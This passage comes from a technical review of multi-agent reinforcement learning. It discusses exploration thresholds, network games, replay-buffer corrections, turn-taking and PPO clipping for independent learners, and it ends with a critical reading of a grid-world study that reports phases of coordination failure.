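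When the players' interests were aligned ($\Gamma>0$), chaos was rare. At low $T$, learning usually reached one of several resting points, although cycles were common when the alignment was weak. Adding players enlarged the range of settings with several resting points. In these games, adding agents that share a task therefore mainly makes equilibrium selection a bigger problem.

The scale used to measure $T$ matters a great deal. With $n$ players and $m$ actions each, a player's reward for an action is averaged over $m^{n-1}$ combinations of the others' actions, so the differences in average reward between its actions shrink quickly as players join. If each player has ten actions and individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives a threshold for $T$ itself of 0.52 with two players and 0.033 with five. Agents that keep the same $T$ while others join such a game become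 more stable because they choose almost at random.

### Rewards that depend only on neighbours

In these random games, every player affects every other. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues argue in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) that agents more often interact through a network. They study network polymatrix games, in which each pair of linked agents plays a two-agent game. An agent picks one action, plays it against all its neighbours and receives the sum of the rewards.

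The interaction strength $\delta$ measures how far linked agents' interests coincide. If $A^{kl}$ holds agent $k$'s rewards against agent $l$, and $A^{lk}$ holds $l$'s rewards against $k$, then

$$\delta=\max_{\text{links }(k,l)}\big\|A^{kl}+(A^{lk})^{\top}\big\|_2 .$$

The matrix inside the norm lists the pair's total reward for each combination of actions. The norm is the largest factor by which this matrix can lengthen a vector. In a zero-sum game the total is always zero, so $\delta=0$. In the original door game a match gives the pair 20 in total and a mismatch gives 0, so $\delta=20$.

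The spectral radius $\rho(G)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix $G$, which has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere. If every agent starts with a positive number and repeatedly replaces it with the sum of its neighbours' numbers, the numbers eventually grow by a factor of $\rho(G)$ per step on average. With 200 agents on a ring, each has two neighbours, so the numbers double each step and $\rho(G)=2$. If all 200 are linked to one another, $\rho(G)=199$. On a star, where one hub is linked to 199 outer agents that have no other neighbours, the numbers grow 199-fold every two steps, so $\rho(G)=\sqrt{199}\approx14.1$.

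Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, consider networks in which every link carries the same game. They prove that if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

$$T>\delta\,\rho(G),$$

there is only one quantal response equilibrium, and the smooth equation converges to it from every start. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* proves that half this product is enough. For links that carry different games, it gives a condition with the largest number of neighbours in place of the spectral radius. On the star, that replaces 14.1 with 199.

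The proof treats exploration as part of the reward by adding $T$ times the entropy of each agent's policy. As an agent changes its policy, this bonus reduces its incentive to go further in the same direction, at a rate of at least $T$. Changes by linked agents can also reinforce one another, at a rate of at most $\tfrac12\delta\rho(G)$. If $T$ exceeds $\tfrac12\delta\rho(G)$, the agents' combined incentive to keep moving in any direction falls as they move. Two resting points cannot then coexist, because the incentive to move from one towards the other would be zero at both points, yet it would have to fall between them.

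The number of agents affects the stability condition only through the network. A ring of 200 agents needs no more exploration than a ring of 20. If every linked pair plays a zero-sum game, any positive $T$ is enough, whatever the size of the network. In Sanders and colleagues' zero-sum games, by contrast, three or more players could behave chaotically over a range of positive exploration rates. The rewards in those games sum to zero across all players, but the games do not split into separate zero-sum games between pairs.

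In the simulations in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, the lowest exploration rate at which learning converged stayed constant as the number of agents in a ring network grew. It rose in proportion to the number of agents in a fully connected network, and more slowly in a star network.

Part of this difference arises because each agent's rewards are summed over its neighbours. An agent with 199 neighbours can change its total reward far more through its choice of action than an agent with two, so its behaviour is less random at the same $T$. If every agent has $d$ neighbours and receives the average reward per neighbour instead of the sum, $\delta$ falls by a factor of $d$ while $\rho(G)=d$, so their product is the same for every such network.

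### Random networks

A designer may control how dense a network is without choosing each link. Leonte and colleagues therefore study random networks in which each pair of agents shares a link with probability $p$. An agent then has $p(n-1)$ neighbours on average. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$,

$$\rho(G)\le (n-1)p+\sqrt{2(n-1)p(1-p)\ln\tfrac{2n}{\epsilon}}+\tfrac23\ln\tfrac{2n}{\epsilon}.$$

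For 200 agents, $p=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the average number of neighbours is about 10 and the bound is 29. If the number of agents grows to 200 million while the average stays at 10, the bound rises only to 47. Both bounds must still be multiplied by $\delta$, a factor the printed theorem omits.

Leonte and colleagues simulated Q-learning with known expected rewards for 4,000 rounds and counted a run as converged if the policies barely moved over the last 300. In a variant of rock–paper–scissors with $\delta=0.2$ and $p=0.05$, an exploration rate below 2 was enough for all 50 runs to converge, even with more than 150 agents. At $p=0.75$, convergence could fail with as few as 25 agents. The same pattern appeared in a game that the theorem does not cover, where each link has different rewards.

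Another experiment used 200 agents in five communities of different density, where any two agents from different communities had a 10% chance of being linked. Over 1,024 runs, agents in the sparser communities settled at lower exploration rates than those in the denser ones. This suggests that using the same exploration rate for all agents may be wasteful, because only the densely linked agents need a high one.

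The simulated thresholds probably depend on the step size as well as the game. The theorem applies to the smooth equation, but the simulations used steps of $\alpha=0.1$, which can overshoot. The effect is easy to calculate for the rock–paper–scissors variant, because uniform play is a resting point at every $T$. With 200 agents and $p=0.05$, the spectral radius is typically about 11, and uniform play is stable above $T\approx1.6$ at $\alpha=0.1$, above 0.7 at $\alpha=0.01$ and above 0.4 as the steps become very small. All three thresholds rise with the spectral radius, so sparse networks are still stable at lower $T$, but smaller steps would also have lowered the thresholds.

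Leonte and colleagues contrast their results for 200 agents with the failures that Sanders and colleagues found with only five. The comparison is loose, because one set of games adds up pairwise rewards while the other draws a separate reward for every joint action, and $T$ is measured on a different scale in each.

### What a unique equilibrium is worth

A condition that guarantees a single equilibrium can prevent agents from coordinating. Suppose 200 robots play the original door game with each of their neighbours. Left and right are interchangeable, so if there is only one equilibrium, every robot must choose left or right with equal probability. Each pair of neighbours then earns, on average, half of what it could.

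The calculation for two robots extends to the network. If the robots start out choosing almost by coin toss, with a slight common preference for one door, that preference changes at a rate of up to $\alpha(5\rho(G)/T-1)$ times its size. Choosing by coin toss is therefore unstable when $T$ is below $5\rho(G)$, and it is the only resting point when $T$ is at or above that value.

| 200 robots | Spectral radius | $\delta\,\rho(G)$ | Coin tosses are the only outcome from |
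|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 40 | $T=10$ |
| Star | 14.1 | 282 | $T=70.5$ |
| All linked | 199 | 3,980 | $T=995$ |

The sufficient condition is four times as strict as necessary here, and the version with half the product is twice as strict as necessary. More importantly, the robots can agree on a door only when the condition fails. At $T=20$, robots on the ring choose at random. On the star, the hub almost always uses one door, and the outer robots follow it 62% of the time. When all robots are linked, they almost always use the same door. The dense network makes convergence to a unique equilibrium harder to guarantee, but it also makes agreement easier to sustain. Both effects occur because a robot's total reward grows with its number of neighbours.

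Distance from a Nash equilibrium does not reveal the problem. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* shows that no agent at a quantal response equilibrium can gain more than

$$\max_k\,T_k\Big[\max_a\ln\pi_k(a)-\sum_a\pi_k(a)\ln\pi_k(a)\Big]$$

by changing its policy alone. For coin tosses this is exactly zero, so they pass the convergence and equilibrium tests perfectly and fail only the test of quality. The paper also proposes reducing the exploration rate of whichever agent has the largest possible gain until learning stops converging. In 500 random games on rings of 15 agents, this brought the agents closer to Nash equilibria. But a central component has to compare the agents and choose whose rate to lower, so the training is no longer decentralised.

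The network door game is also a potential game, with the total reward over all links, counting each link once, as its potential. Leonardos and Piliouras's theorem therefore guarantees convergence at every positive $T$ on any network, but the outcome need not be unique. On the ring at $T=2$, all 200 robots may settle on the same door, but a long stretch of robots using the left door can also border a stretch using the right, with a robot at each border that chooses either door with equal probability. This arrangement is stable under the smooth equation. The robots lose only about one matched pair per border, but they never agree as a group. If all robots are linked, such a split cannot last because the minority gains by switching.

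*Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) identifies an exception. A potential game with a concave potential has a unique quantal response equilibrium at every positive $T$. But when agents have finitely many actions, the expected potential is concave only if no agent's choice changes the reward differences between another's actions, in which case the agents have nothing to coordinate. Convergence in potential games also depends on small learning steps, as Bielawski and colleagues showed with fast-learning drivers.

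### When reach takes the place of links

How strongly agents affect one another may also depend on how close they are. In *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes*, agents compete for positions on a line along which a fixed amount of a resource is spread. At each point, they divide the resource in proportion to their influence there. An agent's influence falls with distance along a bell curve whose width, $\sigma$, is the agent's reach.

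The game always has an equilibrium in which all agents share the resource's average position. Under gradient ascent it is stable if

$$\sigma>\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{n-1}}\;\sigma_B,$$

where $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of the resource. With two agents the right-hand side is zero, so the shared position is stable at any reach. With three agents the reach must exceed 71% of $\sigma_B$, with six 89%, and with very many agents nearly 100%. Extra agents thus make the shared position less stable, but their effect levels off.

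Narrowing the reach changes which outcomes exist. For three agents and a resource with equal peaks at 0.25 and 0.75, the paper reports the outcomes of gradient ascent from 10,000 random starts at each of four values:

| Reach $\sigma$ | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | All three share one position |
| 0.18 | Three separate positions |
| 0.125 | Endless cycling in 97% of runs |
| 0.05 | Two agents at one peak and one at the other |

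With six agents and a reach of 0.18, 60% of starts led to three agents at each peak and the rest to a split of four and two. Removing links from a network weakens agents' influence on one another's choices. A narrower reach can have the opposite effect on stability, because an agent then gains more by moving away from the crowd.

Some outcomes that the paper calls equilibria are stable only against small moves. When the reach is narrow, each peak supplies half of the resource. If four agents share one peak and two share the other, each of the four receives 12.5% of the resource and each of the two receives 25%. One of the four could jump to the other peak and receive about 16.7%, so the split is not a Nash equilibrium. An agent using gradient ascent never makes this move because it would first have to pass through positions where it receives less.

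The paper also tested groups of three and six independent Q-learners. Each agent saw only its own position among 11 points and could move left, move right or stay. The Q-learners left the shared position at a somewhat narrower reach than agents using gradient ascent (0.169 versus 0.188 with three agents, and 0.226 versus 0.238 with six). The paper suggests this is because the coarse grid hides small gains from moving away.

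This is evidence that the first split does not depend on exact gradients, but it comes from few independent runs. The agents kept their value tables from one trial to the next, so the 75 trials in each plotted average were successive stages of the same training. The simulations with 1,000 agents used gradient ascent, so they do not show how independent learners would behave at that scale.

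## Independent learning with neural networks

Most of the learners described so far kept a table of values or action probabilities, with an entry for every action in every state. Tables become impractical when an agent sees camera images or the positions of dozens of other units. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that computes these values or probabilities from the agent's observations.

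In deep Q-learning, the agent adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared TD error

$$\Big[\,r_i+\gamma\max_b Q_i(s',b;\theta^-)-Q_i(s,a_i;\theta)\Big]^2 .$$

Here $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights, which the agent refreshes only occasionally so that the target does not shift with every update. The agent also trains on random batches drawn from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions $(s,a_i,r_i,s')$. Both techniques help a single agent learn steadily, but with several learners the targets also move because each refresh brings in whatever the agent has learned about its partners since the last one. Because all states use the same weights, a partner's change of behaviour in one state can alter the estimates for states where that partner behaves as before.

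### Experience from partners who have changed

Suppose A stores the transition "went left, received 10" in the door game. The record leaves out B's action. It is a real sample of B's behaviour at the time, but it misleads A once that behaviour has changed.

Suppose B's probability of going left drifts evenly from 0.8 to 0.3 while A tries both doors equally often and stores every round in a replay buffer. B went left in 55% of the stored rounds, so A's network learns that left is worth 5.5 and right is worth 4.5. Against B's current policy, left is worth 3 and right is worth 7. A therefore prefers the wrong door, and further training on the same buffer doesn't help. If the game has several states, the stored next states also reflect B's older behaviour and bias A's estimates in the same way.

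The survey *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the transition probabilities in an independent learner's replay buffer as both non-stationary and obsolete. Discarding old experience solves only the obsolescence, because the agent's partners are still learning even when the newest transitions are collected.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Alternate Q-Learning*, give a limit on the resulting error. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, outdated experience shifts the target by at most

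$$\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;r_{\max}\,D,$$

where $D$ is the total variation distance between the partners' current policies and their average policies in the buffer. This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions. At $\gamma=0.99$ the fraction equals 101, so a difference of one percentage point can shift the target by about as much as the largest single reward.

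Early work on deep multi-agent learning kept only a short buffer or none at all. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried two corrections instead. The first multiplies each stored transition's squared error by an importance weight,

$$w=\frac{\text{probability of the partners' stored actions now}}{\text{probability of those actions then}}.$$

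If B went left with probability 0.8 when the rounds were stored and does so with probability 0.3 now, a stored round in which B went left has a weight of $0.3/0.8=0.375$, and one in which B went right has a weight of $0.7/0.2=3.5$. The weighted average reward for A's going left is then the correct value of 3. But the weights for different partners are multiplied together, so with four partners who had all changed like B, the combined weights would range from 0.02 to 150. Foerster and colleagues therefore scaled the weights down and clipped them to between 0.01 and 2, which introduces some bias. In the two-robot example, clipping gives an average of 4.3 instead of 3. Computing the weights also requires every agent to know its partners' past and present policies, so training is no longer decentralised.

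Their second correction, the fingerprint, adds the training iteration and the current exploration rate to the network's input. A's network can then assign left a value of 8 early in training and 3 later. The agents don't need information about one another's policies, as long as they all follow the same exploration schedule.

Foerster and colleagues tested both corrections in StarCraft battles between teams of three or five marines, with a separate agent controlling each marine on the learning side. Agents without a buffer did worst, so even outdated experience was better than none. For networks without memory, fingerprints improved performance greatly and importance weights slightly. Recurrent networks, which carry a summary of earlier observations from step to step, gained less, and nothing in the three-marine battles. Their observations already reveal the stage of training, since allies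 that move erratically are probably still exploring. A fingerprint indicates how old the experience is, but it does not stop the partners from changing.

### Taking turns to learn

The most direct way to keep partners from changing is to let only one agent learn at a time. In Su and colleagues' method, MA2QL, all agents act and store experience throughout, but only one updates its values during each turn. The agents must agree on an order and a turn length, but they do not exchange data or share weights.

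With a shared reward, improvements by one agent at a time can only raise the joint value, so successive turns lead to a Nash equilibrium. Su and colleagues prove this for tables of values, provided that each agent has a single best action in every state and that each turn brings its values within a small error $\epsilon$ of the true ones. A turn needs at most about

$$\frac{\ln[(1-\gamma)\epsilon]-\ln[2R+2\epsilon]}{\ln\gamma},\qquad R=\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

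full sweeps through the table. With $\gamma=0.9$, rewards up to 10 and an error of 1, this is 73 sweeps.

The equilibrium need not be good. In the climbing game, agents that take turns still climb from (c, c) to (b, b) and stop there.

In a random game with 30 states and three agents, MA2QL converged in fewer than 100 learning steps and came close to the best possible reward. Independent Q-learning needed about 2,000 steps and earned less, although both methods used the same number of samples and updates per agent. MA2QL earned less when the order of turns was random, but still did better than independent Q-learning.

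With neural networks, the replay buffer still contains experience from earlier turns, so the proof no longer applies. Turn-taking should still help, because the joint policy changes less while the buffer fills. In three navigation tasks with five to seven agents, MA2QL ended with better joint policies than independent Q-learning, although independent Q-learning learned faster at first in two of the tasks. The independent learners' rewards sometimes fell late in training. MA2QL also did better on simulated robots in which different agents controlled different joints, including one robot with 17 agents. On one of the smaller robots, short turns still left the agents with a poor joint policy.

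### Learning against ideal partners

Jiang and Lu, in *I2Q* (2022), let all agents learn at once, but each learns as if its partners always gave the best possible response to its action. The value of an action is then

$$Q_i(s,a_i)=\max_{a_{-i}}Q(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

where $Q$ without a subscript is the optimal value of a joint action. This does not depend on what the partners currently do. Distributed Q-learning seeks the same values by never lowering an estimate, whereas I2Q finds them by comparing states.

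The method relies on a property of deterministic environments: if a joint action once led from state $s$ to state $s'$, that move remains possible however the partners change. Each agent first learns the value of moving between two states,

$$Q^{ss}(s,s')=r(s,s')+\gamma\max_{s''}Q^{ss}(s',s''),$$

where $s''$ runs over the states reachable from $s'$. No actions appear in this equation, so outdated experience does no harm. For each of its own actions, the agent then finds the most valuable next state to which that action can lead, and runs Q-learning as if that state always followed. With large state spaces, a second network predicts this next state.

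Suppose the robots keep trying until they match, the reward for a match is 10 at the left door and 4 at the right, and $\gamma=0.9$. Staying in the room is worth $0.9\times10=9$, because the robots can still use the left door next time. If A goes left, the best next state has the table through the left door, so left is worth 10 to A. If A goes right, the best next state has the table still in the room, so right is worth 9. B's values are the same, so both robots go left.

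Jiang and Lu prove that I2Q reaches the best joint policy if the environment is deterministic, every agent sees the full state and only one joint policy is optimal. If the doors were equally wide, A might choose left and B right. All agents can break such ties by adding a small random bonus to the reward for each pair of current and next states, but they must agree on the bonuses beforehand. This helps only if the table ends up in a different place depending on the door, because otherwise both choices receive the same bonus.

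When the environment is random, I2Q treats lucky outcomes as the result of good cooperation, as distributed Q-learning does. The possible error shrinks as the assumed next state becomes more likely. In a positioning task with three agents, where an action moved an agent by up to 0.1, I2Q always escaped a poor local optimum when random noise moved the agents by up to 0.03, but not always when the noise reached 0.04 or 0.05.

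Jiang and Lu also tested a game that pays 8 for the best pair of actions, $-12$ if only one agent plays its action from that pair, and 0 otherwise. Independent Q-learners ended up with a reward of 0, while I2Q reached 8. In randomly generated games, more exploration made I2Q learn faster but lowered the rewards of independent Q-learners, because their value estimates depend on how their partners explore.

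*Best Possible Q-Learning* (2023) extends the guarantee to random environments. Its agents compare expected values under the transition probabilities that their partners could produce, so an action that leads to 14 or 0 with equal probability counts as 7 rather than 14. The method converges to the best joint policy if the agents can sample all of these transition probabilities. According to *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a buffer filled while partners change their policies helps agents do this, because it contains experience with many partner policies.

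### One network for several agents

Many systems use a single network for all agents and train it on every agent's experience. This gives the network more data, but training is no longer strictly decentralised. It also means that two agents with the same observations have the same action probabilities.

In the original door game, this similarity helps. If both robots go left with probability $p$, their expected reward is $10[p^2+(1-p)^2]$, which is lowest at $p=0.5$. Learning pushes $p$ towards 0 or 1, and the robots can never settle on opposite doors.

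Now suppose each robot carries its own box and each door has room for only one robot, so the reward is 10 if they choose different doors and 0 if they choose the same one. If both robots independently choose a given door with probability $p$, the expected reward is $20p(1-p)$, which cannot exceed 5. Robots with separate networks can receive 10, because any small difference between their policies grows until each has its own door. Robots that share a network cannot develop such a difference unless they observe or remember different things.

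The usual remedy is to add an agent identifier to the network's input. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) use a list of zeros with a single 1 at the agent's own position. The network receives (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, so the same weights can send A left and B right. However, the network still has to learn to use the identifiers, and one set of weights must represent every role. Papoudakis and colleagues cite earlier evidence that sharing weights in this way can become a bottleneck when the agents differ.

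### Limiting each policy update

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) does without a long-lived buffer and instead limits how far a policy moves in each update. An agent collects a batch of experience with its current policy, makes several passes over it and then discards it. Let $\lambda$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and $A_i$ the action's estimated advantage. The agent maximises the average of

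$$\min\big\{\lambda A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\lambda,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A_i\big\},$$

where clipping replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. If $c=0.2$ and an action with probability 50% turns out better than average, the agent gains nothing by raising its probability above 60%. Its partners therefore face a less abrupt change from one batch to the next.

In independent PPO, every agent applies this rule using only its own observations. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta et al., 2020) tested it on SMAC, a set of battles in which each agent controls one unit against the game's built-in opponent. Without clipping, the agents did poorly on all six maps compared, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for the loss. Clipping therefore does more than slow learning down. Perhaps it also blocks the occasional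 large policy change that would disrupt the other agents.

Policy changes add up across agents. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) defines $d_j$ as the average total variation distance between agent $j$'s old and new policies. If the agent's probability ratios stay between $1/(1+c)$ and $1+c$, then $d_j$ is at most $c$. To keep the total change of $N$ agents below a limit $\delta$, each can use $c=\delta/N$. With a limit of 0.5, $c$ can be 0.1 for five agents but only about 0.02 for 27.

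Sun and colleagues prove that an update changes an agent's expected reward by at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sum_j U_j-\frac{2N\gamma\xi}{1-\gamma}\sum_j d_j\right],$$

where $U_j$ is the estimated gain from agent $j$'s change and $\xi$ is the largest possible size of an advantage. They take this as a guarantee of steady improvement, but it is too weak for that. The estimated gains can't add up to more than $2\xi\sum_j d_j$, so the expression is negative for every change of policy once $\gamma$ exceeds $1/(N+1)$. For two agents that is one third, far below the discount factors in common use. In the corresponding theorem for a single agent, the penalty shrinks with the square of the policy change, so an agent can make it negligible by taking small enough steps. Here the penalty and the possible gain shrink at the same rate.

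The experiments better support adjusting the clipping range. On four SMAC maps, a range of 0.1 gave higher rewards than larger ranges. With ranges of 0.5 and 1.0, learning soon stalled, especially with 10 or 27 agents. With five or eight agents, a range of 0.01 was so small that the policies hardly improved. Clipping also limits the ratios only loosely, and some exceeded 1.2 with a range of 0.1.

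### How independent learners compare with centralised training

Researchers had long used independent learners mainly as a simple baseline for centralised methods. But in 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO did better on three difficult SMAC maps than QMIX, a leading method that combines the agents' values into a joint value during training. They also compared independent PPO with MAPPO, a version of PPO whose value estimates use the full state of the game. The table shows the median percentage of test battles won after 10 million steps.

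| SMAC map | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 |
| 3m | 100 | 100 |
| 2m_vs_1z | 100 | 100 |

The MAPPO figures come from a separate study, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also saw worse results on difficult maps when they gave their own value networks the full state. Sun and colleagues later found almost no difference between the two methods on four other maps when they used clipping ranges suited to the number of agents. The large gaps in the table are therefore probably due partly to implementation and tuning.

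Both studies show that independent PPO agents can do without a centralised value estimate. Because the agents in each study shared one network, however, the results do not show that entirely separate training works as well. Jiang and Lu, whose agents share no weights, acknowledge that decentralised methods may perform worse than QMIX on difficult SMAC maps.

Papoudakis and colleagues widened the comparison to nine algorithms, including three independent learners, on 25 cooperative tasks, with and without shared weights. Su and colleagues cite this benchmark as evidence that independent Q-learning comes close to centralised methods in a few tasks, including SMAC. The benchmark's comparisons between PPO and Q-learning need care because PPO and the other methods without a replay buffer trained on ten times as many samples.

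Success in StarCraft may not carry over to other tasks. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many methods that lead on the StarCraft benchmark SMAC and a football simulator can fall behind standard methods in fully cooperative tasks such as cooking, foraging and warehouse work. All 11 algorithms tested use centralised training, so the benchmark does not rank independent learners, but it is a reason not to generalise from independent learners' results in StarCraft.

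Independent learners remain standard baselines. *Coordination Matters* (2026) includes independent Q-learning and independent PPO alongside centralised methods, and *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) treats independent PPO with shared weights as a separate variant. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls independent methods surprisingly strong, especially when agents share weights and have symmetric roles, but considers more structure necessary when their roles, observations or constraints differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) finds that independent learning works in simple cooperative tasks but struggles in complex ones.

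### Which tasks cause failure

Independent learners can succeed with partial observation. SMAC agents see only part of the battlefield, yet independent PPO does well there with the last few observations as input. Problems arise when an agent sees too little to choose a good action. Jiang and Lu used only two agents in their partially observed robot tasks, because an agent that controls and observes just one or two joints cannot learn a strong policy.

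Penalties for failed cooperation are a greater obstacle. In a Stag Hunt task with a penalty of 2, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that both independent PPO and several centralised methods that build a joint value from individual ones suffered from relative overgeneralisation, so centralised training alone does not solve the problem. They suggest that SMAC avoids it because agents can coordinate through a sequence of easier steps instead of all having to act correctly at the same moment. Level-Based Foraging, a benchmark in Papoudakis and colleagues' study, has no such easier steps when several agents must lift an item together.

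If a task requires different roles, the outcome also depends on whether the agents can behave differently. In one of the maze games that Papadopoulos and colleagues use, two agents do best on opposite sides of the map. Separate networks or identifiers let each agent take a different side. Agents that share a network without identifiers can do so only if their observations or memories already differ.

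## Crowding and scale in a grid world: a reported phase structure

Yamaguchi kept the algorithm fixed and varied the size of a grid world and the number of agents in it, whereas the StarCraft and robot benchmarks compare algorithms on tasks of fixed size. The agents succeeded together on small, sparse grids, fluctuated at intermediate settings and failed on large or crowded grids. Yamaguchi describes these as three phases with sharp boundaries and attributes them to kernel drift, the change in each agent's effective transition kernel during training. Joint success did fall as the groups grew, but much of the reported phase structure could come from how the study measures success and stability.

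### The task and the learners

The agents start on a square grid with $L$ cells along each side and try to reach a single goal cell. At each step, an agent stays where it is or moves up, down, left or right, and receives a penalty of 0.005. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and then stops moving. An episode lasts at most $8L$ steps. With $N$ agents, the density is $\rho=N/L^2$.

Yamaguchi tested grid sides of 8, 16, 24 and 32 and agent densities of 0.03125, 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The study omitted the largest grid at the highest density because it would have needed too much computing time, which left 19 conditions with between 2 and 288 agents. Each condition had 50 runs with different random seeds, and each run lasted up to 1,500 episodes.

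The agents use double deep Q-learning, in which the current network picks the best next action and an older copy of that network estimates the action's value. They explore with the epsilon-greedy rule. The share of random actions starts at 100% and falls by 2% of its current value each episode, reaching its 1% minimum after about 230 episodes.

All agents share one replay buffer and one network, which takes agent identifiers as part of its input, so their training is not decentralised, although Yamaguchi calls it fully independent Q-learning. Each update draws on the whole group's experience and changes every agent's policy at once.

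The task also demands less coordination than the study's vocabulary suggests. An agent's reward for arriving does not depend on whether the others arrive, and agents gain nothing by arriving together. They mainly affect one another by getting in the way, but how much is unclear, because Yamaguchi does not say what happens when two agents try to enter the same cell, or how many can occupy the goal.

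### Two measures and a distance

The cooperative success rate (CSR) is the share of $K$ episodes in which every agent reaches the goal:

$$\mathrm{CSR}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\{\text{all agents reach the goal in episode }k\}.$$

Yamaguchi describes these as separate evaluation episodes in which agents always take the action they estimate to be best. According to the caption of the main success map, however, its data come from the last quarter of the training episodes, when agents still took 1% of their actions at random.

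The stability index uses the variance $v$ of the TD errors within training episodes:

$$S=1-\frac{v}{v_{\max}},$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the largest variance in any condition. That condition scores 0, and one with half as much variance scores 0.5. The reasoning is that when other agents' policies keep changing, an agent's value targets keep moving and its TD errors vary more. A high $S$ should therefore indicate weak kernel drift.

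The phase distance combines the two measures:

$$d=\sqrt{(\mathrm{CSR}-\tau_{\mathrm{CSR}})^2+(S-\tau_S)^2}.$$

The reference values $\tau_{\mathrm{CSR}}$ and $\tau_S$ are the 60th percentiles of the two measures across all conditions. If they were 0.4 and 0.6, a condition with a success rate of 0.9 and a stability index of 0.8 would have a phase distance of 0.54.

### From joint arrival to jams

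On small grids with few agents, both measures were high. With 16 agents on the grid of side 16, arrival times soon converged. The rate at which agents reached the goal together, which Yamaguchi calls co-reach, rose smoothly.

With 18 agents on the grid of side 24, the spread of arrival times and the co-reach rate repeatedly collapsed and recovered. Yamaguchi places this condition in a fragile region, where the phase distance is below about 0.4, and interprets the cycles as synchronisation competing with kernel drift. The 32 agents on the largest grid synchronised only partly.

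The remaining regime, which Yamaguchi calls jammed or disordered, covers larger and more crowded grids, where the success rate was near zero. With 144 agents on a 24 × 24 grid, arrival times stayed far apart and agents rarely reached the goal together.

The type of instability also changed with density. These are the reported patterns for the grid of side 24:

| Density | Agents | TD-error variance | Variance of the gradient's size |
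|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125 | 18 | Stays high | Rises gradually |
| 0.0625 | 36 | Grows throughout training | Rises later |
| 0.125 | 72 | Levels off early | Levels off early |
| 0.25 and above | 144 or more | Weakens | Grows sharply late in training |

Yamaguchi concludes that kernel drift prevents the agents from settling near the boundary between regimes. At high density the drift is weaker, but noisy gradients keep the agents from recovering.

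Across all conditions, co-reach was high only when agents arrived at similar times. Yamaguchi infers that synchronisation is necessary for lasting coordination, but part of the relation between co-reach and arrival times is automatic. If all agents arrive soon after the start, their arrival times can't differ much. An agent that arrives very late widens the spread and is also more likely to miss the time limit.

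### When every agent must arrive

When a group succeeds only if every agent reaches the goal, the success rate falls with group size even if individual agents do not get worse. If each agent reaches the goal in 95% of episodes in every condition, independently of the others, the whole group succeeds with probability $0.95^N$, where $N$ is the number of agents. The table gives $N$ and this probability for each condition.

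| Side | $\rho=0.03125$ | $\rho=0.0625$ | $\rho=0.125$ | $\rho=0.25$ | $\rho=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2: 90% | 4: 81% | 8: 66% | 16: 44% | 32: 19% |
| 16 | 8: 66% | 16: 44% | 32: 19% | 64: 4% | 128: 0.1% |
| 24 | 18: 40% | 36: 16% | 72: 2% | 144: under 0.1% | 288: under 0.1% |
| 32 | 32: 19% | 64: 4% | 128: 0.1% | 256: under 0.1% | not run |

These hypothetical agents do not learn or obstruct one another. The table still shows success at small sizes and low densities, a band of intermediate results, and a large region where almost every episode fails.

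The same arithmetic produces a critical density. Yamaguchi multiplies density by success rate to get an effective throughput, which peaks at an intermediate density on medium and large grids and then drops. If each agent succeeds 95% of the time, this product is largest at about 19.5 agents whatever the grid size, so the peak density is $\rho=19.5/L^2$, or 0.08 for a side of 16 and 0.03 for a side of 24. A peak that shifts with grid size is therefore not by itself evidence that the agents interfere with one another.

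Real agents' failures tend to fall in the same episodes. *SIGMA* (Liao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports how often individual agents, and whole groups, reached their goals in maps of rooms under several planners, including PRIMAL, in which each agent chooses its moves from a local view. On a 20-by-20 map, increasing the number of PRIMAL agents from 4 to 16 lowered the share of agents that arrived from 93.5% to 88.6%, but the share of episodes in which all arrived fell from 79% to 30%. With 32 agents, 82% arrived, and the whole group succeeded in 2% of episodes. If the agents had failed independently, the whole group would have succeeded in only about 0.2%. These tests used trained policies, so no agent was learning during them.

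The comparison also indicates that crowding has an effect of its own. All 64 agents guided by the SIGMA planner arrived in 39% of episodes on the 20-by-20 map and in 96% on a 60-by-60 map.

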